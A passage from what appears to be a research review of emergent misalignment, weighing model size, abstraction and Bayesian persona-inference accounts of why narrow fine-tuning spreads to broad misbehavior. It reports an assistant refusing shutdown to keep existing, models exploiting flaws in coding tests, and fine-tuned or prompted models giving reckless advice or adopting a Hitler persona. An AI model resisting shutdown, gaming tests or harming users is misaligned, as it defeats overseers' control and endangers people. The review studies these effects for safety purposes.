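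But the gain from adding layers shrinks quickly. For inputs with a score of 0 and targets with a score of 0.9, one hidden layer gives 0.63 and ten give 0.87. Going from 35 layers to 60, roughly the gap between a small and a mid-sized open language model today, raises the score only from 0.892 to 0.895. In this theory, depth alone can't explain a large difference between modern models. More training may not help either, since the score can rise above its final value and then fall. Yang and colleagues tested only one language model, Gemma 4 E2B, which is one of Google's smallest, so evidence about size has to come from elsewhere.

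### Tracing an answer back to training texts

The idea that larger models generalize more abstractly goes back largely to an experiment on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which texts in the training data had done most to make a given answer likely. An influence function estimates how the answer's probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of a text z:

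influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take the gradient of f, the log-probability of the answer under study.
2. Take the gradient of the training loss on z, with a minus sign. This is the push that training on z would give the weights.
3. Correct that push with the inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix that records how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, and one more text moves them very little.
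4. Multiply the corrected push by the gradient from the first step. If they point the same way, z makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has two weights, and increasing either one raises the answer's probability at the same rate. The loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. A text that pushes only on the first weight then has a tenth of the influence of a text that pushes equally hard on only the second. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

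The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats layers separately, and they considered only the weights in one type of layer. For most of their experiments, they searched at least ten million sequences, which is a fraction of the training data.

In the best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant declines and says it would prefer to "continue existing and learning." For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text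 was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These texts had few words in common with the exchange but shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

Other questions gave similar contrasts:

| Task | Influential text, 810 million | Influential text, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an AI should trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A passage about parody that also contains "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
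| Name Canada's prime minister, falsely | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | A satire about Brexit |
| Work out how many clips Natalia sold | A lawsuit over clips in an elevator accident | A calculation of how many friends each of four girls has |
| Complete a search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

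Grosse and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not score abstraction numerically, and not all of the examples were the top-ranked texts. The contrast also disappeared for simple facts. For example, when the answer was that people often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index, the influential texts for both models contained that information.

A more systematic test used translations. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for each of two questions, the shutdown question and one about water, then translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated answers. Their influence rose gradually through the models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. Matching words can't explain this, because the texts and answers are in different languages. But the test covers only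 two questions.

Even the largest model was sensitive to word order, although a model can evidently connect a plea for survival with a story about a lonely computer. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped no more than a sentence that gave the name but not the office. Similarly, at every model size, texts with English before Mandarin helped with translating into Mandarin far more than the same texts in the reverse order.

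### Whether influence functions find the right texts

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the method on data whose effect they knew. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern removed. They then selected test sentences that only the first model handled correctly. That model must have learned to handle them from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

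The method's results were uneven. Among the ten texts it ranked highest, up to 86% contained the right pattern for "there are few cars," but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself." For facts, the share was at most 35%. A standard search formula that only matches words found the right sentences for reflexives every time. Many of the method's misses were still relevant, though, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could count as indirect support for "the boy hurt himself."

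These results make it unlikely that the differences between the 810-million and 52-billion-parameter models are just noise, because the method finds relevant texts on average. They also give reason not to treat the scene with Hal as the text that taught the larger model to resist shutdown. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method worked well only when Sindlinger and colleagues compared a text's influence on the correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect one. But Grosse and colleagues ranked texts only by their influence on the given answer.

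The test's models use the GPT-2 architecture from 2019 and have at most a few hundred million parameters, so they are all smaller than the smallest model in the 2023 experiment. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against a slower, more direct calculation, but for language models they did so only at 810 million parameters. At 52 billion parameters, where the interesting results are, the main evidence that the method works is that its output makes sense to a reader.

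Another problem with the comparison across sizes is that every model received the same answers, which came from a fine-tuned assistant. An untuned model with 810 million parameters would be unlikely to write a thoughtful refusal to be shut down. For that model, the calculation shows what would make a very improbable answer slightly less improbable, and text may help only by sharing words with the answer. The small model could be unable to produce the behavior at all, which is different from producing it but representing it superficially.

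### Concepts shared between languages

Later work on languages looked directly at models' internal components. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

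This agrees with the translation test, which used a different method, so both results are more credible. But Anthropic compares only two models and does not give the size of either. The models may also differ in how much text they were trained on in each language. The researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

Models other than Anthropic's also share features across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with separate mechanisms for producing each one. Because they varied the training mixture, their work also suggests that training data may influence abstraction, apart from model size.

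### Truth as a direction

The clearest evidence about linear readouts concerns factual truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave simple true and false statements to Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some statements had the form "x is larger than y" and others "x is smaller than y." They plotted each model's activations along the two directions of greatest variation.

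In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty." In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. This pattern would appear if the model represented whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. In the 70-billion model, true statements separated from false ones in the same direction for both kinds. The abstraction score for truth across the two kinds would go from strongly negative in the 13-billion model to positive in the 70-billion model.

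Probes also transferred better in the larger models. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. These probes detected more than plausible text. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Among negated statements about Spanish words, true statements tended to be less probable, with a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on data like this.

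A probe can accurately detect information in a model's activations even if that information never affects the output. To test whether the model used the directions their probes found, Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model now labeled them true. They also subtracted it from the activations for true statements and checked whether the model labeled them false. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the new label as it was for statements where that label was correct.

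| Data the direction came from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
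| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a probe. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes from the two methods were almost equally accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that the simpler method found from the cities data was about five times as effective at changing the answer, so probe accuracy alone is weak evidence about what a model uses.

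The rows for number comparisons support the abstraction hypothesis best. A direction from arithmetic changed the 70-billion-parameter model's answers about Spanish vocabulary much more than it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's. This is close to what the hypothesis requires, which is that a single internal change affects an unrelated topic more in a larger model. But the simpler direction from the cities data worked no better in the larger model than in the smaller one. The direction for probable text also worked surprisingly well in the smaller model, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the more probable ones. Some of what looks like a truth direction in that test could therefore reflect how probable the text is.

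Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell whether the models represent truth or what people commonly believe. They also tested only one model family.

### Abstract subjects

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) studies how models represent the relations between concepts. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs," corresponds to a direction and a threshold in activation space. A concept is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds, so the region for "eagle" should lie inside the region for "bird." Xiong tested this on words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The words came from three physical categories (animals, plants and food) and two abstract ones (events and cognition).

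Across LLaMA-3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did modestly better on the groups of physical attributes, such as fur and feathers, and much better on the groups of abstract attributes. Small models already seem to handle the physical attributes well enough. Malice is an abstract attribute, so the result is relevant to emergent misalignment.

However, "abstract" here describes the subject matter rather than how the model represents it. A model could represent events, an abstract subject, in a way that depends heavily on wording. The physical groups also had less room to improve, since Xiong's method recovered their attributes with an accuracy score of 80 to 83% in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 72 to 75% for the abstract groups. GPT-4o decided which attributes each word has, so a larger model might score better on debatable cases partly because it agrees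 more with another large model.

### Forming a representation and using it

A small model may have the right representation but fail to use it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tested this with eight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. They told each model that the days of the week now came in a scrambled order. Then they compared the distances between the days' activations with the distances the new order would imply.

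In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the activations matched the new order closely (a correlation of 0.87) and no longer matched the usual order (−0.03). Smaller models often formed a rough version of the new arrangement, but some kept the usual order, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model formed almost no new arrangement.

To check whether the models used these arrangements, David and Fomin asked which day follows a given day and replaced that day's activation with another's. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model always answered with the day after the substitute, following the scrambled order under the scrambled rule and the normal week under the normal rule. The 12-billion Gemma and 27-billion Qwen models also passed the test under both rules. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the substitution worked only in early layers, and often under only one order.

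If the weekday results also hold for traits, comparing probes alone would understate the difference between small and large models, because a small model could contain a readable "harmful" direction that has little effect on its answers. The arrangement of the days also depended on what the prompt said about them, so a harm direction that researchers find in plain statements may differ from the one that is active while a model processes a coding exchange.

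### A mismatch in sizes

These experiments make it likely that larger models represent at least some content more abstractly. Influence functions, shared features, probes and substitutions have different weaknesses, but their results mostly agree. It is much less clear whether this can explain the size effect in emergent misalignment, because abstraction and breadth do not increase over the same range of model sizes.

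With insecure code, the trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found depends on models with 200 billion parameters or more. The experiments on abstraction in models of published size stop at 70 billion parameters, and several of the improvements appear in much smaller models. Probes for truth transfer well at 13 billion parameters, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model uses a scrambled week correctly. Abstraction could explain the results on insecure code only if it kept increasing well beyond 70 billion parameters, and these experiments provide no evidence that it does or doesn't.

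Abstraction seems to grow across much of the range from 4 to 70 billion parameters, but Domingues and colleagues found no matching growth in how far misbehavior spreads, possibly because the models come from different years. A 12-billion-parameter model from 2026 may represent text as abstractly as a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. If so, a comparison of recent models would show little difference in abstraction or in how far misbehavior spreads. If the models' ages don't explain the result, the kind of abstraction these experiments measure is not enough to make the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

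### From truth and language to character

Truth is a property of a statement, and a sentence shares its meaning with its translation, but character is a property of a speaker that shows up across many statements. A model could represent truth along one clean direction and still have no single direction for malice that applies both when it sets file permissions and when it gives medical advice.

There is some reason to expect that larger models also represent character more abstractly. Training rewards a model for representing anything that helps it predict text on many topics, including the speaker's disposition. Grosse and colleagues found that when an assistant played a role, the training texts that most influenced its responses were mainly examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which they took as a sign of imitation. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a scene about a fictional computer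 apparently contributed to how an AI assistant speaks about itself. This finding is closer to character than anything in the work on truth. But the scene and the assistant's answer both openly express a wish to go on existing, while nothing in insecure code expresses hostility.

A shared direction for truth could produce some of the evidence for the abstraction hypothesis without any change in the model's character. Reckless medical advice is usually false. If fine-tuning on it pushes a model along a general direction for falsehood, the model should also do worse on TruthfulQA, and the decline should be larger in models where that direction is more widely shared. Schreiber and Goldstein reported this pattern. This would still be a kind of abstraction, but the model would have generalized falsehood rather than malice. Insecure code is harder to explain this way, since code that copies a file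 and loosens its permissions contains no false statement.

The two-by-two score could be used to test the hypothesis more directly. Researchers could collect harmful and harmless examples of code and of medical advice, match them for length and wording, and compute α in models of several sizes from one family. If the hypothesis is right, α should rise with size, and models with a higher α should show more misalignment after fine-tuning on code. None of these studies measured this. Nadaf's directions for a reckless and a cautious speaker are closer to what the test requires, but they come from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

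The studies also did not test fine-tuning on narrow data. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretrained models and left fine-tuning for later work. The other experiments on large language models examined representations that the models already had. Fine-tuning could change many behaviors at once through a direction they share, but measurements of an unchanged model cannot show whether training on insecure code would affect that direction or only the model's coding habits.

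## Fine-tuning as inference about who would write the training data

On the inference account, a model that learns to write insecure code becomes hostile in other contexts because the code is evidence about its author. Harmless data provide a cleaner test of this idea than insecure code, which is harmful in itself and conflicts with the model's safety training. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes through 208 examples in which the assistant gave archaic names for birds. Afterward, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it would say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

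No single example in such a dataset looks suspicious. Qureshi concludes from the interview with Evans that filtering out harmful examples one at a time is not enough, because a model can combine harmless clues with what it learned in pre-training and infer a much broader character.

### Three explanations for an old bird name

Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation. For a hypothesis H about the assistant and training data D,

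P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

The prior, P(H), is how plausible the hypothesis was before fine-tuning. The likelihood, P(D | H), is how probable the training answers would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors for all hypotheses add up to 1.

At least three hypotheses could account for the bird names:

- The assistant is a modern one that occasionally uses an old name.
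- The assistant is a 19th-century speaker.
- The assistant is a 19th-century speaker only when the subject is birds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the modern assistant would give an archaic name 1% of the time, while the 19th-century speaker and the birds-only version would each do so 50% of the time. The prior probability is one in a million for the 19th-century speaker and one in a billion for the birds-only version, and the remaining probability goes to the modern assistant.

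| Examples seen | Modern assistant | 19th-century speaker | 19th-century on birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 86.1% | 0.09% |
| 208 | about 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Each example multiplies the odds of a 19th-century speaker over a modern assistant by 50, so four examples are enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. But the last two hypotheses fit the bird names equally well, so their odds stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many examples the model is trained on. Whether the model answers 38 states or 50 therefore depends only on the prior.

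The prior may favor the broad hypothesis because nineteenth-century books and letters contain old bird names alongside old facts about everything else, and few texts are by someone who uses old bird names but has modern political views. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, describe this preference as a Bayesian version of Occam's razor, in which one broad concept is preferred to a collection of narrow patches because it explains more varied evidence.

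The argument's weakness is that nobody measured these priors before seeing the result. A modern assistant quoting an old field guide also fits the data, and it isn't obvious that a model should assign this a prior a thousand times lower than a real Victorian. If GPT-4.1 had used old names only for birds, the same formula with a different prior could have explained that too.

Betley and colleagues also report that a model fine-tuned to name Israeli dishes became more focused on Israel when the subject was not food. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes the analysis as showing that training strengthened broad persona features, active even on unrelated inputs, rather than task-specific features. A shift toward a broad hypothesis should produce this pattern inside the model. But a feature for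 Israel might represent either a topic or a speaker, so a simple association between dishes and their country would explain the result almost as well.

### Bad advice in several fields

The calculation also quantifies the prediction that training on bad advice in several fields changes a model more broadly than training on the same amount in one. Suppose the prior probability is one in 1,000 for a generally bad adviser and one in 100 for an adviser who is bad in just one particular field. If all the bad advice is medical, the narrow hypothesis is 10 times as likely as the general one. If the advice covers medicine, finance, sports and code, the narrow hypothesis requires four separate faults. If those are independent, its prior is one in 100 million, and the generally bad adviser is 100,000 times as likely.

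Nadaf tested this prediction by spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains. The model became more broadly misaligned than two controls together could explain. One control combined the weight changes from separate single-domain runs, and the other used equally varied harmless data. This is some of the better evidence for inference rather than accumulation, although it comes from a single model.

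### How size could enter the calculation

Bayes' rule doesn't mention the number of parameters, so size has to work through the likelihood or the prior. The likelihood is the simpler case. Take two hypotheses about who wrote the insecure code, a malicious programmer and a careless one. After n examples,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + n · g

where g is the average advantage per example of the malicious hypothesis, measured in natural logarithms. A value of 0.001 means that the model considers a malicious programmer about 0.1% more likely than a careless one to write exactly that answer. If the model can't tell the two kinds of programmer apart at all, g is zero, and no amount of data will change the odds.

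With invented prior odds of 1 to 10,000 against malice and the 6,000 examples of the original experiment, small differences in g have large effects:

| Advantage per example (g) | Total evidence (n · g) | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 0.0015 | 9 | 45% |
| 0.002 | 12 | 94% |

A model that reads code only twice as well as another, in this sense, could infer that the author is almost certainly malicious when the other infers that the author is almost certainly careless. Gradual growth in abstraction could therefore change the inference abruptly, which might explain why insecure code has a reliable effect only in very large models. However, different choices of numbers can put this jump at any model size.

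A larger model's better reading of the data matters much less when the data are obviously bad. If reckless medical advice has an advantage of 0.05 per example for a small model and 0.1 for a large one, the small model needs 184 examples to reach even odds and the large one needs 92. Several thousand examples would take both well past even odds, so better reading doesn't explain the strong correlation between model size and the effect of training on medical advice.

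More data should therefore also make up for a smaller model. In the table's terms, a model with an advantage of 0.001 per example reaches even odds after about 9,200 examples, and one with 0.002 after about 4,600. An experiment could test this by giving small models more distinct examples of insecure code. If they stayed harmless no matter how many they saw, weak evidence per example would not explain why.

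Model size could also affect generalization through the prior, though the direction of this effect is uncertain. A larger model may have a richer idea of a malicious programmer, but it may also know more innocent reasons for writing insecure code, such as preparing an exercise for a security class. Knowing these narrower explanations better would make it generalize less.

### The persona selection model

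In *The persona selection model*, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah extend the inference account to AI assistants in general. They compare a pre-trained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters to write them. Post-training, the phase that turns the model into a chatbot, refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

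This explanation applies to fine-tuning on archaic bird names as well as on insecure code, since a person who uses those names is more likely than others to believe that there are 38 states. It also explains why a training prompt that requests insecure code can prevent broad misalignment, because writing the code then no longer suggests malice.

On this view, demonstrations are only one way to give a model evidence about the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

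Text about other people should have less effect, because it isn't evidence about the Assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding consistent with this. In four open models, fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs with the same content did. The format alone could also explain this difference, since the test questions are also instructions.

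How widely a learned behavior spreads also seems to depend on the persona that the training prompt evokes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins and exploiting flaws in coding tests, using 15 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) for each. Before training, they averaged each model's activations under every prompt and measured how far each average lay from the one for the model's default prompt. Behaviors trained under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

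They also reduced the distance directly, by training a model under a "playful" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default. This brought the two averages close together. Then they taught the model to exploit coding tests under the playful prompt. Without the first stage, it exploited tests 18.5 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others, and with the first stage this difference vanished. For goblins, the difference only fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points. So changes to something near the default assistant do tend to spread, but how much depends on the behavior. The experiments concern spread between prompts, not between topics. They also show that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already have a default persona of this kind, so larger models don't differ simply by having one.

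### Is fine-tuning really conditioning?

On a strict reading of the account, fine-tuning only updates the model's distribution over authors, an operation called conditioning in probability theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss this reading but consider it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

One of their reasons is that post-training also changes text that the Assistant does not write, such as the outcome of a coin flip in the user's message. In one test, where heads meant a harmless task and tails a very harmful one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pre-trained model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Learning about the Assistant's character shouldn't change the odds of a user's coin flip. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes.

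Post-training also adds some features that the pre-trained model lacked, although these made up under 1% of features in one study that Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite. Small models appear to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, interpretability researchers would overestimate how much of a model's behavior comes from existing personas.

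Ordinary training also departs from Bayes' rule. Reading the same example twice provides no new evidence, but a second epoch changes the weights again. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, none of which named him. The model identified itself as Hitler in 71% of answers to questions about its identity after two epochs and in 99% after five. Schreiber and Goldstein removed most of the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o by reducing the learning rate, which also has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

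Strict conditioning on thousands of examples would also make the model nearly certain, with a posterior close to 0 or 1 for almost any value of g. But GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions only 20% of the time. The account could be adjusted by discounting the evidence, so that the total becomes β · n · g, where β depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. It could also be adjusted by assuming that the model has become confident in a character who is hostile only some of the time, such as a sarcastic one. Either change would fit the 20%, but each adds a quantity that nobody has measured independently.

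### Tests of the prior and the evidence

If fine-tuning mostly shifts weight among existing personas, the pre-trained model's own answers should help predict where a fine-tuned model will go wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested this on 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Across the questions in each test set, harmlessness scores before post-training correlated with those after narrow fine-tuning at about 0.3 on average. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. Predictions from the models' activations on the questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, accounted for 20 to 50%.

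They note that the prior can't be the whole explanation, because the same model would then go wrong on the same questions whatever data it was fine-tuned on. The inference account agrees, since it holds that the data also matters, through the likelihood. They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, once with the most upvoted answers and once with the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as the account predicts, but the upvoted ones caused some too. This second result is more troubling for the account, because it is hard to see how a popular, presumably correct chemistry answer is evidence of a bad character.

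Nadaf found something similar in the first step of training. He calculated the cosine between that step and a change that would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable than aligned ones. It was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat, and almost zero for a random direction. So at this stage, the push toward misalignment didn't depend mainly on how badly the data reflected on their author. Training on any real text seems to produce some of it, and an inference about the author's character could explain only the rest.

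Fine-tuning may also damage the personas it is supposed to select among. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when answering questionnaires in character. In the fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or a harmless control. Bayesian updating would make one character more probable without making the others harder to tell apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

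Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not settle what role model scale plays, but they say that a model's abilities limit how well it can portray a character. So a small model might infer a malicious assistant as readily as a large one but portray it badly, and the usual coherence filter would then discard some of the evidence. They also expect that much more post-training could give models goals that belong to no persona, in which case the inference account might fit the largest future models less well than it fits today's. They saw no sign during 2025, however, that their account was becoming less useful.

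### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If emergent misalignment is an inference about the author, bad examples in the prompt should produce it too. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) placed 16 examples of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice before a question on another subject. A second experiment used common misconceptions as the examples, such as the belief that red angers bulls. The researchers took their questions from the broader set of 48 in the original work on insecure code, left out those on the same subject as the bad advice, and counted misaligned answers the same way as the original work. Without any examples, the models gave essentially no misaligned answers.

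| Model | Rate after bad advice (95% interval) | Rate after misconceptions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% (17.3–25.5) | 24.2% (19.7–28.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% (11.5–13.4) | 15.9% (12.2–19.5) |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% (4.4–8.4) | 7.7% (5.1–10.2) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% (4.6–8.1) | 4.5% (2.6–6.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% (1.1–2.1) | 3.8% (2.1–5.6) |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% (0–1.1) | 0.7% (0–1.4) |
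| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% (0.8–1.4) | 1.3% (0.3–2.4) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% (2.5–6.5) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Afonin and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model from the same developer in nine cases, and treated a difference as real if the intervals did not overlap. The larger model had the higher rate in five cases and the lower rate in one, and the other three were ties. They conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible.

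The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. Three of the five increases are between an 80-billion-parameter model that gave no misaligned answers and Qwen3 Max, which has over a trillion parameters. The method used to calculate the intervals gives an observed rate of zero an interval of zero width, so any rate clearly above zero counts as higher. But with at most 400 to 500 answers per model, a model that gave no misaligned answers could still have a true rate as high as 0.6 to 0.8%, which reaches the bottom of the intervals for Qwen3 Max. The other two increases are between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, whose sizes Google does not publish. In the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.9% against 11.5%).

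These models also differ in ways other than size. Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 both have a trillion parameters, but after fine-tuning on misconceptions, Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before answering, was misaligned about five times as often.

The kind of example mattered, roughly as the inference account suggests. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time with conspiracy theories, but only 3.1% of the time with logical errors, such as denying that all positive numbers are positive. People who believe conspiracy theories are a recognizable type, unlike people who get tautologies wrong. Correct answers also acted as counterevidence. When a quarter of the 16 examples were true, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 24.2% to 7.9%, and when half were true it fell to 1.6%.

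Insecure code had no effect on the four models that received 64 examples of it. Afonin and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between code and conversation. Consistent with that explanation, Qwen3 Max answered a question about a hangover by writing a web application. On the inference account, there may also have been too few examples. If each one carries as little evidence as in the invented figures above, 64 of them add up to about 0.1, far too little to overcome a strong prior against malice.

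### A conflict between safety and context

Afonin and colleagues explain their results differently. They propose that the model has learned both to give safe answers and to continue the pattern in its context, and that bad examples bring the two into conflict. Of 264 reasoning traces from misaligned responses, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, an inexperienced diver planned to test equipment alone in the ocean. Gemini 3 Pro answered, "Nothing bad will happen," after a reasoning trace that included the point that safety warnings would break the pattern.

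To test this explanation, they added an instruction about which aim to put first. For Gemini 3 Pro after misconceptions, "Prioritize Safety" reduced the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, while an instruction to prioritize the context raised it to 41.2%. Prioritizing the context also raised the rates of the Kimi and Qwen models, but not Grok 4's.

These results fit the proposed conflict, but they are hardly evidence against inference. An instruction to be safe would reduce harmful answers under almost any explanation, and an instruction to follow the context effectively asks the model to write as the author of the examples would. The reasoning traces are more informative, because they suggest that the model often recognizes what kind of answer the examples call for and knowingly gives it, without changing its own standards of what is harmful. This would be hard to extend to fine-tuning,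 because a fine-tuned model answers questions with no bad examples in its context. If larger models are more susceptible in context, the reason may be that they are better at continuing patterns, which would not show that they also generalize fine-tuning more broadly.

### Where prompts and fine-tuning diverge

Experiments with a single persona follow the Bayesian pattern more closely. Berczi and colleagues put the harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. The model rarely identified as Hitler after one or two facts, did so about half the time after six, and almost always did after 15. Evidence that adds steadily to the log odds produces this kind of S-shaped curve. The model's average alignment score also fell, from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

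The effect also appeared in Qwen3-Next (80 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), but it took more facts to produce. Susceptibility therefore decreased with total size across the three models. Because the models come from different developers, this trend is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, but it does not support the abstraction hypothesis.

Putting bird names or Israeli dishes in the prompt had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts don't point to a coherent persona that the model knows well. But fine-tuning on the bird names did make GPT-4.1 talk like a 19th-century speaker, so at least one model has such a persona. If prompts and fine-tuning gave the model the same evidence about who would write the text, and it used that evidence in the same way, the bird names should have had an effect in the prompt too.

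The difference may arise because a model can treat examples in a prompt as a game. When a reader tried a similar experiment with prompts, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes remarked that the questions seemed to describe a person from late 19th-century Austria or Germany, then discussed that person's likely views rather than answering as that person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behavior, and that personas induced by a prompt are largely role-play. Their early results suggest that fine-tuning more often makes a model adopt the character as its own. The model in the prompt experiment had inferred who would have written the answers, as the account requires, but could still respond without adopting that persona.

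## Experiments that keep the behavior and change the implied intent

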